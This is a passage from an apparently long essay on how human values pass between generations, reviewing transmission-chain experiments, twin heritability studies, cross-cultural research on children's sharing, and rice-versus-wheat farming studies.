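Study 2 has the best evidence for deontic inference. Participants randomly assigned to read a bare command rated eating the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than those assigned a command with a reason. The rating for "unsafe" also rose, from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth, although the original text said only that Glerks disliked the berries. Learners who were given no reason for the command apparently assumed, wrongly, that the berries were unsafe.

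In Study 3, a rule against eating certain berries spread among Glerks, even though the berries did them no harm. The first generation gave "forbidden" an average rating of only 1.39, and 9% of them simply told their children not to eat the berries. By the fourth generation, 44% did. The average rating rose by 0.63 per generation, which would put it at about 3.3 by the fourth, so the typical participant was by then close to undecided about whether eating the berries was forbidden. The sensible command, not to give the berries to Hibbles, made up only 3% of messages by then.

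In Study 5, the ratings for "allowed" and "permitted" didn't clearly fall, probably because the sample was smaller. The estimated changes were about as large as in Study 1, which had six times as many participants. Ratings for "forbidden" rose about as fast when people advised a newcomer as when they advised a child, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a parent's authority.

In Study 4, the first generation was given a rule without a reason. The rule largely held, with "forbidden" still at 4.93 in the fourth generation, but the share of commands given without a reason fell from 91% to 63%. More participants added that the berries were unsafe, which nobody had told the first generation. So people invent reasons as well as lose them. If one in five teachers who have a reason leave it out, and one in ten who have none make one up, the share giving a reason settles at a third, where losses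 and inventions balance (0.2 × 1/3 = 0.1 × 2/3), and by then nearly all the reasons are invented.

Ratings rose in chains that started with a warning and fell in chains that started with a rule, so both may have been moving toward what learners found most likely from the start. If so, the reason disappears because people want to be brief, but learners hear a rule because they already expect one. All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States. The same short messages might remain advice in a society where elders mostly advise and seldom forbid.

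Martinez (2024), in *Taught rules*, explains the sense of wrongness differently. Adults teach useful behaviour by watching what children and newcomers do and correcting them, and correcting someone means treating what she did as a mistake. On this account, a girl whose father scolds her for taking too much stew learns his disapproval along with the rule, even if he explains the rule fully. Nobody in the Glerk experiments corrected anyone, so people can come to judge an action forbidden without correction, but they may still need correction before they mind when someone does it. Martinez presents this explanation as an idea that needs more theory and evidence.

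### What keeps the useful part of a message

Experiments with invented languages suggest that a chain of learners can simplify too much. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes one in which participants learned random words for 27 scenes of coloured shapes in motion. Each participant studied half of the scenes and then named all 27, and the answers became the next participant's lesson. After ten generations the languages were much easier to learn, mainly because a few words now covered all the scenes. Some languages had only two words.

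*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalysed these chains and found about four different words for all 27 scenes in the last generation (an average of 0.14 per scene). About 16 words survived in other chains, where the experimenters filtered each lesson so that no word stood for two different scenes.

In a later version, published in 2015, pairs of participants learned a language and then used it to tell each other which picture they meant. The pictures showed three shapes, each in four textures. When newcomers had to learn the language, the beginning of a word came to indicate the shape and the end the texture, so seven word parts were enough to give all 12 pictures different names. When the same pair kept playing without newcomers, the words stayed about as random as at the start. Kirby concludes that learning makes a language simple, communication keeps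 it expressive, and a language needs both to become systematic.

The participants who wrote about Glerks taught what they had learned but never had to use it. None of them had to decide, for example, whether a starving Glerk may eat the berries after boiling them, which only someone who knows the reason for the advice can answer. Real families do face such cases, so we might expect reasons to last longest in advice that people often apply to new situations. Moral advice may not behave like invented words, but researchers could test this by adding a few such decisions to each generation of the chain.

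Learners can also preserve difficult knowledge by choosing good teachers. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues had 3,450 people try to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and paid them more for using fewer comparisons. Two methods became common. The easier one was a fixed list of 15 comparisons. The better one sometimes needed only five, but it was hard to explain and copy because each comparison depended on the results of earlier ones.

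The participants formed 20 populations of 12 generations each. In ten of these, participants could see how well possible teachers had done, and the better method came to dominate eight. When participants couldn't see this, the easier method dominated nine of the ten populations in the last generations. Although 65% of those who learned from a high performer didn't become high performers themselves, the better method survived because so many people tried to learn it.

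This supports the idea that useful summaries have to be selected by their results as well as compressed, but values are harder to select this way than sorting methods. People can get a sorting score within minutes, whereas the benefits of honesty may take decades to appear and are hard to tell apart from luck. A follow-up study found that people passed on the difficult methods mainly by demonstrating them and less by describing them. Partington and colleagues gave their participants only a written message, whereas a girl who spends years at her grandmother's stall sees much of what "Don't cheat people" leaves out.

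### Advice when money is at stake

The participants in the Glerk studies were rating an imaginary society. They may have known the rule about purple berries without sharing the value behind it, just as a tourist may know that a country forbids photographs of its airports without feeling that taking one would be bad. Keeping the rule also didn't require them to give anything up.

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied advice among people who did have something to lose. Ten students at a time played an anonymous game for real money. In each of ten rounds, they could put up to 50 cents into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. If nine students gave 50 cents and one gave nothing, the free rider earned 90 cents and the others 40. Students could also choose to punish, and each punisher took 10 cents from anyone who gave too little.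 Four punishers would cut the free rider's earnings to 50 cents, which is what each student would have earned if all ten had given 50 cents. At the end, each group wrote advice, and the next group heard it read aloud.

When more of the advice favoured punishing, groups punished more in the first round, before they had any experience of the game. But the cost of punishing mattered more in the long run. When it cost 1 cent, punishing first died out and then recovered over the generations until four or five students in each group chose it. When it cost 5 cents, it never became established. Baum and Richerson started one series at each cost with strong advice, in which nine out of ten earlier players recommended punishing. Even so, punishing fell to zero in the 1-cent series before it recovered, and in the 5-cent series it fell to a low level and stayed there.

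So advice alone didn't create a lasting willingness to make sacrifices, at least in sessions of an hour and a half, though advice to contribute remained common throughout. Baum and Richerson point out that everyone, including free riders, benefits when others contribute. A group can therefore keep praising a norm whether or not its members have internalized it.

People in these games also responded to what the rest of the group had heard or said. In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, contributions rose over three generations when someone read the advice aloud to the whole group. In a second experiment by Baum and Richerson, some players came back as experienced "elders". When one elder or none recommended punishing, 14% of newcomers did it, compared with 38% when two elders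 recommended it. Players may follow advice that others have heard, or that two people agree on, because of what they expect the group to do or because they have evidence that the advice works. They could do so for either reason without valuing the rule as an end.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

Partington and colleagues mention that forgetting the reason for a rule could make the rule either weaker or stronger. They imagine that handshakes began as a way to show that neither person held a weapon. People who no longer know this can't defend the custom against someone who wants to abolish it. But they also can't notice that the reason no longer applies, so they may keep shaking hands long after everyone has stopped carrying swords.

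Some farmers in south-west China seem to keep a rule in this second way. Derung households that farm together divide the harvest equally between households, although most people in the study would rather divide it by work done. They also guess correctly that their neighbours would approve of the change. ASU News' *New research* (2025) reports that Yan, who ran the study, had expected some payoff to explain why they keep the rule, but found that they keep it because they want to follow tradition. One participant said, "we do what we have always been doing."

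This is good evidence that a rule can last without being useful or popular, but it is less clear what the farmers value. They may care about tradition in general and very little about equal shares, in which case they would have followed a different tradition just as readily. If so, losing the reason for the rule has preserved it without making it one of their values.

A practice can also last without ever having been useful. Saral, Singh and colleagues ran a transmission chain in which participants developed solutions to a problem, and found that costly solutions with no effect can arise and persist because they appeal to people. So a rule's survival doesn't show that there was once a good reason for it. For example, the Glerks' descendants would be wrong to conclude that their ancestors must have known something about purple berries.

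### An experiment on motives

Researchers testing whether a chain of advice produces values would have to give people a private reason to break a rule after its purpose has gone. Players could move goods along either of two roads on a screen. The purple road is shorter, but a robber there takes more than the short cut saves. First-generation players learn about the robber and write advice for the next players, and part of what they earn depends on how much those players earn. The chain runs for four generations, and by the end many players should have read only "Don't take the purple road".

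The experimenters then remove the robber, explain truthfully that he was the reason for the advice, and let everyone watch several carts pass safely. Each player now makes one more trip, alone and anonymously, and earns twice as much on the purple road. This works like the sugar-water test with rats, since avoiding the road no longer serves its original purpose. Players who avoided the road only because of the robber should now take it. If people come to value avoiding the road for its own sake as the advice is passed on, more players should stay away in the fourth generation than in the first.

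Some players would avoid the road for other reasons. Most people in the traffic-light experiments waited for green, so the researchers should first measure how readily each player follows rules. Gächter and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the rule if different proportions of others followed it or disapproved of breaking it. Researchers could use the same questions to identify players who avoid the purple road whatever others do or think. To test whether a useful origin makes any difference, they could also run a chain that starts with a pointless ban on the road and never has a robber.

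If the two generations behaved alike, the Glerk results would reflect what people believe is forbidden rather than what they want. If the fourth generation gave up more money, that would be the first direct evidence that advice turns into a value, as the compression view claims, though only for a rule that people had known for an hour. In a longer test, parents could teach their children a harmless rule against swinging on a fragile gate, tell only half of the children the reason, and replace the gate a few months later. If the compression view is right, only the children who never heard the reason should still feel bad about swinging on the new gate.

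## How much of a person's values comes from culture, family and genes

Parents who teach their daughter to be cautious have also given her their genes. If she grows up as cautious as they are, the cause could be the teaching, the genes or both. The same is true of honesty and piety. Experiments with invented creatures or games for money can't separate these causes.

Researchers disagree about how much of the content of people's values comes from culture. In shard theory, genes provide a few crude rewards, and a person learns the rest. Many moral psychologists think instead that evolution supplied a first draft of morality, which experience then revises. *Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) describes several versions of this view. Haidt proposes that people inherit categories for judging actions, such as care and harm or purity and degradation. Hauser proposes that they inherit a tendency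 to develop particular rules, such as a ban on sex between siblings. Even people who think that nearly everything is learned accept that babies like sweet things without being taught, and those who emphasize evolution accept that detailed rules, such as the Somali rules for blood money, are not in the genes.

### Comparing twins

Researchers can separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing how alike identical and fraternal twins are. Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues (2023) review this method, called the classical twin design, in *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour*. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they value tradition, genes are probably the reason.

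The calculation splits the differences between people into three parts. Heritability, h², is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², is the share that goes with anything that makes children raised together more alike, such as their parents' religion. The rest, e², covers whatever makes twins differ, including separate friends, accidents and careless answers to the questionnaire. Identical twins share all of h² and c², and fraternal twins share half of h² and all of c²:

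r_identical = h² + c²

r_fraternal = ½h² + c²

Here r is the correlation between twins, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives

h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. For conformity, the correlation was 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between same-sex fraternal twins. Heritability is therefore 2 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 0.36, the shared environment is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, and the remaining 0.60 is e², which covers the nonshared environment and measurement error. The last column of the table gives the genetic share from the paper's fuller model, which also used data from parents and opposite-sex twins.

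| Value | Identical twins | Fraternal twins, same sex | h² | c² | e² | Genetic share in the fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Conformity | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Hedonism | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Achievement | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.90 | −0.41 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The estimate for achievement is negative, which is impossible for a share. This may be because some genes affect achievement only in combination, and fraternal twins rarely inherit the same combination. Chance could also explain it. With about 135 pairs of each kind of twin, the heritability of conformity has a margin of error of roughly ±0.4, so single estimates from a study of this size are unreliable.

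The formula also assumes that other people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If identical twins have more friends in common, for example, and pick up values from those friends, h² will be too high.

Even if the heritability of conformity were exactly 0.36, that would mean that 36% of the variation in conformity between children in a population is associated with their genetic differences, not that 36% of one girl's conformity comes from her genes. If schools began to treat every child identically, heritability would probably rise, even though nobody's genes had changed.

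### What twin studies of values have found

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The family environment usually had weaker effects, and experiences that twins didn't share mattered for every value.

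That range makes values look more heritable than they probably are, because it leaves out the estimates that weren't significant. *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* measured Schwartz's ten values in 695 Australian twins. Heritability ran from 10.8% for power to 38% for conformity, and environmental factors best explained differences in achievement. Among the German children Kandler and colleagues studied, however, achievement had the largest genetic share of the eight values measured, and security had none.

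Genes seem to matter from an early age. *Values in middle childhood* used pictures to measure the values of 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Genes accounted for 29% of the differences between children in self-transcendence, 47% in self-enhancement and 31% in conservation. Openness to change showed no genetic influence at that age.

Evidence on moral outlook is more mixed. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that theories like Haidt's assume some genetic differences in morality, but the only direct test published by then had found little sign of them. More recent results fit the assumption better. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, describes a study by Timothy Bates of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58% for the belief that everyone's welfare should count equally and 42% for the willingness to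 harm some people for the greater good. Growing up in the same home made little difference to either.

The estimates vary too much to rank values by how genetic they are. But the same general pattern appears in several countries and age groups: moderate genetic effects, weak family effects and a large remainder that neither explains.

### Whether heritable values refute shard theory

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings of this kind to argue that shard theory is too close to a blank slate. The theory's developers assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. They argue, for example, that genes can't directly make people fear death, because each brain forms its own concept of death and genes have no way of locating it. Miller replied that genes don't need to locate anything. They build slightly different brains, just as they build slightly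 different spines and retinas, and natural selection keeps the ones that work. He also listed dozens of heritable traits, including religiosity, attitudes to dishonesty and political values (about 40% heritable).

Miller's reply about spines is good, but heritability is weaker evidence against shard theory than it looks. Suppose two girls get the same hugs for telling the truth, but one finds hugs twice as rewarding. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the value of honesty approaches 20 for her and 10 for the other girl. An identical twin of either girl would share her sensitivity to hugs and end up valuing honesty about as much. Researchers would then find that honesty was heritable, although each girl had learned it entirely from rewards. Shard theory allows for this because, in the theory, genes build the reward system.

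The weak effect of the family is harder for shard theory to explain. The same parents praise and scold all the children in a home, so if reward events shape values, siblings should end up with similar ones. A defender could reply that siblings receive different rewards in practice, as when one daughter's joke gets a laugh at dinner and her sister's doesn't. That is possible, but it would mean that parents don't control most of the rewards that matter.

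Miller's evidence also comes from differences between people in the same society, so it can't show why societies differ. Suppose that people in one village share eight meals out of ten with their neighbours, people in another share three, and genes account for 40% of the differences in sharing within each village. The gap between the villages could still be entirely due to custom, in which case babies swapped between them at birth would grow up to share about as much as the people around them. A twin study in either village would give the same 40% whether or not custom explained the gap. Genes are an unlikely explanation for differences as large as those between the herding peoples of northern Kenya, since neighbouring groups usually differ far more in their norms than in their genes.

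Twin studies measure what makes people differ, so they can miss large effects of culture. If everyone in a country learns that slavery is wrong, that lesson doesn't make any pair of twins more alike than another. Twin studies also miss values that everyone inherited through evolution. People have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, since most people with fewer lost one through accident or illness. If all humans inherited an equally strong concern for fairness, its heritability would be zero too. Twin studies therefore can't show how much of the content of human values comes from evolution.

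### When children start to act like local adults

Comparing children who grow up in different societies is a better way to see what culture adds. If young children behave alike everywhere but older children behave like the adults around them, the older children probably learned that behavior.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tested this in eight societies, including Berlin, Phoenix and the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They asked 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults to choose between two trays. One tray gave the participant two tokens and an absent stranger none, and the other gave each person one. Participants could exchange tokens for sweets, stickers or, for most adults, money. Before choosing, everyone in the main comparison watched a video of a local adult saying that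 both choices were fine.

Adults differed a lot between societies. In Phoenix 54% chose to share, compared with 20% of the Hadza and 20% of the Shuar, who farm and hunt in Ecuador. Young children didn't follow this pattern. The youngest in Berlin and La Plata, Argentina, were the least likely to share, although adults in those cities were the most likely. From about age 8, children tended to share more in societies where adults shared more, and the link became statistically reliable at about 10.

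House and colleagues also showed some children in six of the societies a video in which an adult called sharing right and keeping both tokens wrong, or the reverse. Children shared more after hearing that sharing was right and less after hearing that it was wrong. The effect of the pro-sharing video became reliable at about age 6 or 7 and then grew somewhat, though the evidence for growth was borderline. So children became more willing to give something up for a norm at roughly the age when their choices began to resemble those of local adults.

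This is good evidence that children learn how much to share from their society, although older children in Pune, India, and on the Pacific island of Tanna shared less than the adults there did. House and colleagues suggest that adults in both places disagreed about what was right, so children had no clear example to follow. The study also compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up, and it covered eight societies, which is few for estimating how closely children match adults.

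An earlier study of six societies, *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), found that children in all six became less likely to share as they approached middle childhood if sharing meant giving something up themselves. House and colleagues didn't find this decline. They think this may be because children in the earlier experiments sat face to face with the other child, which could have made the youngest more generous.

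It is harder to tell whether the older children had acquired a value. An experimenter laid out the tokens and saw what each child chose, so a ten-year-old might have shared to make a good impression. In Berlin and Phoenix, even four-year-olds followed the videos, and House and colleagues raise the similar possibility that children there took "right" to mean "what adults want me to do".

The game can also miss values a society takes seriously. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game, with sweets, in two villages in the Republic of the Congo. The BaYaka, who live mainly by foraging, believe that anyone who has food must share it with those who ask. Yet in the game, BaYaka adults shared with another BaYaka only about 40% of the time. Their Bandongo neighbours, who fish and farm, shared with their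 own people about 45% of the time. The estimate for children too young to have learned any norm was 42%.

Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children in both groups learn their sharing norms by middle childhood, but the game provides little evidence for this. If adults and small children share about equally often, there is hardly any change with age from which to estimate when learning happens. The estimates of when children finished learning were also imprecise, with margins of error running from about age 5 to about age 20.

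### Parents and peers

Most of the adults asked in these villages said they had learned from their mothers to share within their own group. Of 31 BaYaka, 26 named their mothers, 15 their fathers and 11 their peers. Among 35 Bandongo, the numbers were 26, 23 and 9. Most Bandongo remembered instruction, such as a father telling his daughter off for eating everything she had cooked, while most BaYaka remembered watching others. One man said he had taught himself to share "by looking at other people".

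Data from Kandler and colleagues, who gave the twins' parents the same questionnaire, suggest a much smaller role for parents. The correlations between parents and children were low, from −0.02 to 0.23. Parents and children share half of their genes, so genes alone should produce a correlation of about half the heritability. For self-direction, that is half of 0.38, or 0.19. The actual correlations were 0.13 for mothers with both daughters and sons, 0.14 for fathers with daughters and 0.23 for fathers with sons, which leaves very little similarity for upbringing to explain.

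Across the eight values, parents' influence on their children's environment accounted for about 1% of the differences between children. Other influences that twins shared, perhaps including common friends, accounted for 7%, genes for 26%, and everything that twins didn't share for 65%. Correcting for unreliable answers raises the genetic share to 37% and lowers the unshared part to 50%.

The villagers' memories and the German figures are compatible. If every mother in a village teaches her children to share, mothers may be the main route by which the value spreads, but it makes no difference which mother a child has. A child whose mother forgot to teach it would learn it from her aunts and playmates. Similarly, the German parents and children alike rated power lowest of the eight values and put benevolence at or near the top, so parents may well have passed on a ranking that nearly all families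 share. Such shared teaching wouldn't show up in the correlations. Parents may also want their children to hold values that they don't hold themselves, and two children can react to the same parent in opposite ways. Those influences wouldn't show up either.

Family affects some attitudes more than others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, by Kandler, Instinske and Bell, covered 1,440 German twin families. Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, reports that parents who favoured obedience and convention tended to marry each other, and gave their children both their genes and a home that encouraged the same attitudes. The home had almost no effect on whether children wanted some social groups to dominate others. This is probably because families argue about obedience every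 day, while relations between social groups seldom affect daily life at home.

Researchers had expected the influence of a shared environment to fade as twins grew up. In this study it was absent at 15 but substantial at 21 and 27, perhaps because twins talk more about politics once they can vote. However, most of the differences between the age groups weren't statistically significant. A separate study, described in PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, found that changes in social ideology over time came mainly from environments that twins shared. This fits the idea that genes help to set a person's initial views, while events change the views of whole families or communities.

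Values also still change considerably after children leave primary school. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026), the correlation between teenagers' scores three years apart was only 0.30 for freedom of action and 0.56 for obeying rules. Studies of seven- to eleven-year-olds could therefore miss much of the influence of friends.

Direct comparisons of parents with friends are rare and hard to interpret. Thompson, Cristea and Tamariz (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake*, asked 192 British students about their own attitude to the vaccine and the attitudes of their parents and best friend. The students' attitudes correlated at 0.74 with their mothers', 0.64 with their fathers' and 0.62 with their best friends'. These correlations are much higher than Kandler and colleagues', but the students were guessing what the others thought,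 and people tend to assume that those close to them agree with them. The students may also have chosen friends who already agreed with them, and the study couldn't separate a mother's influence from the effect of the genes she passed on. When students got on badly with their parents, the best friend's vaccination seemed to matter more than the mother's. This fits Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, in which people adopt the values of those they care about.

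Studies of adopted children would help separate the influence of culture from that of genes. The essay *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that in one kind of family model, the two become indistinguishable if parents pass values on through teaching at the same rate as through genes. Researchers can then tell them apart only by studying children raised by people who aren't their biological parents.

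### Whether people are born ready to learn norms

Even if children learn all their norms, evolution could have given them a special ability to do so. In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed a norm acquisition mechanism that detects signs of a norm, such as an angry reaction to someone who jumps a queue, and infers what the norm is. A second mechanism then stores the norm and makes the child want to follow it and punish people who don't. On this theory, genes supply none of the norms' content, but they ensure that children come to value following a learned norm for its own sake. Children would normally internalize norms this way, without needing years of affection and scolding.

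House and colleagues similarly take their results as evidence of a universal psychology for norms, because children's responses to the videos developed alike in six very different societies. But children can develop a skill at similar ages even if the skill didn't evolve. Most children in countries with schools learn to read at around the same age, and reading was invented far too recently for natural selection to have produced the ability. All six societies presumably have adults who correct children, and that might be enough to explain the similar development.

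Heyes thinks that moral psychologists are too quick to call a trait innate when it appears early. In a 2007 experiment, babies aged 6 to 10 months watched a shape with eyes try to climb a slope while one shape seemed to help it up and another seemed to push it down. Most babies later reached for the helper, and many psychologists concluded that people are born with a moral sense. Nobody pointed out until 2012 that the helper had appeared along with a bouncing movement and the hinderer along with a collision, so the babies may just have liked the bouncing. Other laboratories have found the preference in only 37% of their experiments.

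Empathy may also be partly learned. Newborns cry when they hear crying, and they cry more at recordings of their own cries than at those of other newborns, and less at those of a six-month-old. Heyes infers that what looks like inborn sympathy arises because they have learned to connect the sound of crying with their own distress. In another experiment, adults saw a grimace while smiling, or a smile while grimacing, just 16 times. They were then more likely than other people to smile at grimaces and grimace at smiles.

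Heyes suggests that morality might be a "gadget", something that children build out of ordinary abilities with the help of culturally inherited information. This would require children to learn *from* other people, not only *about* them. A boy who notices that pushing into a queue makes people angry has learned about them. If he picks up his grandmother's contempt for greedy people from the way she says "greedy", he has learned from her, because he now shares her attitude, even if she didn't mean to teach it. Only learning from others lets cultural selection improve a morality over generations. Heyes doesn't claim to have shown that morality develops this way, and says that existing research can't settle the question.

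To make their case, Sripada and Stich would need evidence that children acquire norms from less experience than ordinary learning requires, or that some children can't learn norms although they learn other things normally. The experiment with the invented Squarefaces, in which a single sentence changed children's attitudes, gives some support to the first possibility. But those children already understood language and had years of practice at believing adults, so the experiment doesn't show that they used an ability specific to norms.

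Heyes would need to show that the ability depends on what children see and hear. Researchers can test what children are able to learn in a laboratory, but they have to observe children's daily lives to find out what they have the opportunity to learn. They could record how often adults in different homes correct children or use words like "greedy" and "fair", then show the children House and colleagues' videos at each age from 3 to 8. If children who hear little of this respond to norms as early as the others, an innate mechanism becomes more likely. If they respond later, that would suggest experience matters, and including adopted children would show whether the parents' genes explain the delay instead.

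Even with a delay, we wouldn't know whether the children had learned from others or only about them. Bandongo and BaYaka children would be good participants for testing that, since Bandongo adults mostly remember being instructed and BaYaka adults mostly remember watching. If norm learning is a gadget, Bandongo children might learn a new norm better from an explanation, and BaYaka children might learn it better by observation.

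## Whether values follow the conditions people live in

Twin studies can't explain why the average person in one society values obedience or equality more than the average person in another. One possible explanation is that people in different societies live differently. If values are short summaries of which actions are useful, herders, rice farmers and office workers should hold different ones. When people's work or families change, their values should change too, after a delay.

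Most of the evidence fits the idea that values follow the conditions people live in. Living conditions seem to shift some attitudes within a lifetime, and the children of migrants keep part of the outlook of a country they never lived in. But these effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. None of the studies follows a value as it spreads, so they can't show that it spread because it was useful.

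### New rewards and old neighbours

Rigoli and Lennon call their theory of such changes value evolution. When a society's laws, technology or economy change, some people start to experience different rewards and punishments, which gradually change what they want. But people also imitate each other's aims, and because most of those around them still hold the old values, imitation slows the change.

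In this theory, French serfs learned to value obedience because lords punished defiance. Then the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the surviving peasants could bargain much harder with their landlords. Some historians argue that peasants then came to want freedom and autonomy, which would explain why they revolted so often in the following decades. Serfdom ended in many places. Rigoli and Lennon call this kind of change in values a passive pathway, because the peasants had done nothing to cause the plague. In an active pathway, a group's values first change its conditions, which then change its values. Their example is Max Weber's argument that Protestants who valued thrift helped build early capitalism. Living under capitalism may then have led the same class to want luxury goods and free trade.

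The revolts are weak evidence of a new value, though, because serfs may have wanted freedom all along and rebelled once they had a chance of getting it. The plague would then have changed their transition function but not their reward function. A historian would need to know what peasants wanted before the plague, when asking for it was pointless.

Rigoli and Lennon use the early Industrial Revolution to illustrate how imitation slows changes in values. They speculate that a few English employers did well with new textile machines and came to value innovation, while a larger number kept the guilds' respect for tradition and regulation because most people around them did.

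The delay is longer when more people copy the previous generation. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 30% of each generation take their values from present conditions and the other 70% copy the previous generation. If everyone held the old value at the start, 70% still hold it after one generation, 49% after two and 24% after four. If 95% copy, 36% still hold it after twenty generations, or about 500 years.

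Rigoli and Lennon think some delay in changing values is useful, because the old values have worked fairly well and a group that changes together can keep cooperating. Whether a child should copy her parents depends on how often conditions change. If her parents' values suit her life 90% of the time, and she would find suitable values by herself 70% of the time, she should copy them. If conditions change so often that her parents' values suit her life only half of the time, she shouldn't.

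Giuliano and Nunn tested this idea with climate records in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*. They measured how much the climate varied from one 20-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900. They found that people whose ancestors lived in more stable climates put more weight on tradition today, and that their customs have changed less. The pattern appeared across countries, across ethnic groups and among the descendants of immigrants. Nunn points out elsewhere that relying on tradition can be the best strategy in the long run and still leave people with unsuitable values whenever the world changes.

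If the compression view is right, people in stable societies should pass on mostly procedures and few values. They may do that and still value tradition, because "keep to the old ways" sums up a long list of procedures in a few words.

### Three explanations for the same match

Suppose rice farmers are more loyal to their friends than wheat farmers. Selection of inherited values could explain this if loyal rice farmers had better harvests, others copied them, and parents passed loyalty on to their children. The farmers could also be responding directly to their conditions. Each may learn from her own life that she needs her neighbours, whoever her parents were. Evolutionary psychologists call differences of this kind evoked culture. A third possibility is a common cause, such as a warm climate that favours rice and, for some unrelated reason, loyalty. In that case, farming itself has no effect.

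| What happens | Selection of inherited values | Direct response | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials assign people to a new crop | values change over generations | values change within years | values don't change |
| A family moves abroad | the children keep some of the old values | the children's values suit the new country | the children's values follow the cause, such as the family's wealth |
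| Two countries become equally rich | their values can stay different | their values become more alike, if wealth is the condition that matters | their values become more alike, if wealth is the cause |

Rigoli and Lennon's theory combines direct response, through reward, with inheritance, through imitation. It therefore predicts something between the first two columns.

### Farmers assigned to rice or wheat

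Before modern machinery, paddy rice took about twice as many hours of work as wheat. *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores potentially linked to agriculture* explains that rice farmers also often shared irrigation, and sometimes had to flood and drain their fields at the same time. A farmer who quarrelled with her neighbours could lose her crop. Rice farming might therefore make people more collectivistic, meaning that they give more weight to close relationships and less to their own independence. People in southern China, where farmers grow rice, seem more collectivistic than people in the wheat-growing north. But the south is also warmer and has a different history, which might also explain the difference.

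*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) studies a case in which the government chose which crop people farmed. In the mid-1950s, it founded two state farms, one for rice and one for wheat, 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in northern China. The farms have almost the same temperature and rainfall, but most of the wheat farm lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, which makes large-scale irrigation too expensive. Officials sent ordinary citizens, former soldiers and young people from the cities to both farms, apparently without considering which crop they were used to. When young people arrived from a rice-growing province in 1960, each farm got nearly the same number. Hardly anyone had farmed the land before, and the same state organisation ran both farms and changed policies at both at about the same time.

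Researchers gave 234 farmers three tests in 2017. In the first, the farmers drew circles to represent themselves and their relatives. People in individualistic countries tend to draw themselves larger. In the second, they imagined business deals with a friend and with a stranger, each of whom might turn out honest or dishonest, and said how much they would pay to reward or punish them. In the last, they chose which of two things belonged with another. A rabbit, for example, could go with a carrot, because rabbits eat carrots, or with a cat, because both are animals. People in collectivistic countries more often choose the carrot.

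| What rice farmers did, compared with wheat farmers | Size of the difference, as a correlation | Compared with earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| drew themselves less large next to their family | 0.18 | about two-thirds of the gap between Britain and Japan |
| favoured the friend over the stranger more | 0.18 | about half of the gap between the United States and Singapore |
| paired things by relationship more often | 0.15 | 28% of the gap between northern and southern China |

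A correlation of 0.18 means the crop accounts for only about 3% of the differences between farmers. The second result came mostly from rice farmers punishing the dishonest stranger more harshly, which shows that collectivism isn't the same as being kinder to people in general.

The third result is fragile. It appears only after adjusting for differences between the two groups, such as age and mothers' education. The farmers also volunteered, so they may not be typical. The main weakness is that the study compares only two farms. The statistics treat each farmer as a separate case, although there is only one comparison between farms. Any other difference between the farms, such as a popular manager or the wheat farm's poor soil, could have caused the result. A study of twenty pairs of farms would be far more convincing.

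Still, the study rules out many common causes, including latitude, most of regional history and people's own choice of crop. Competition between groups is also an unlikely explanation, because the farms were only about 60 years old and the New Guinea estimate was that competition needs at least 500 years to spread a single practice. That leaves direct response and fast copying within each farm.

A water shortage let Talhelm and Dong examine this further. Since 2000, about a third of the families on the rice farm have had to grow dry crops each year, in rotation. How much rice a farmer had grown that year made no detectable difference to her answers, while the difference between the two farms remained. So people's answers don't simply follow their own recent work. But a farmer growing dry crops for a year still lives among rice growers and knows she will need their help again soon, so we can't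 tell whether she learned from her neighbours or from her own earlier years of growing rice.

### Cousins, clans and the medieval Church

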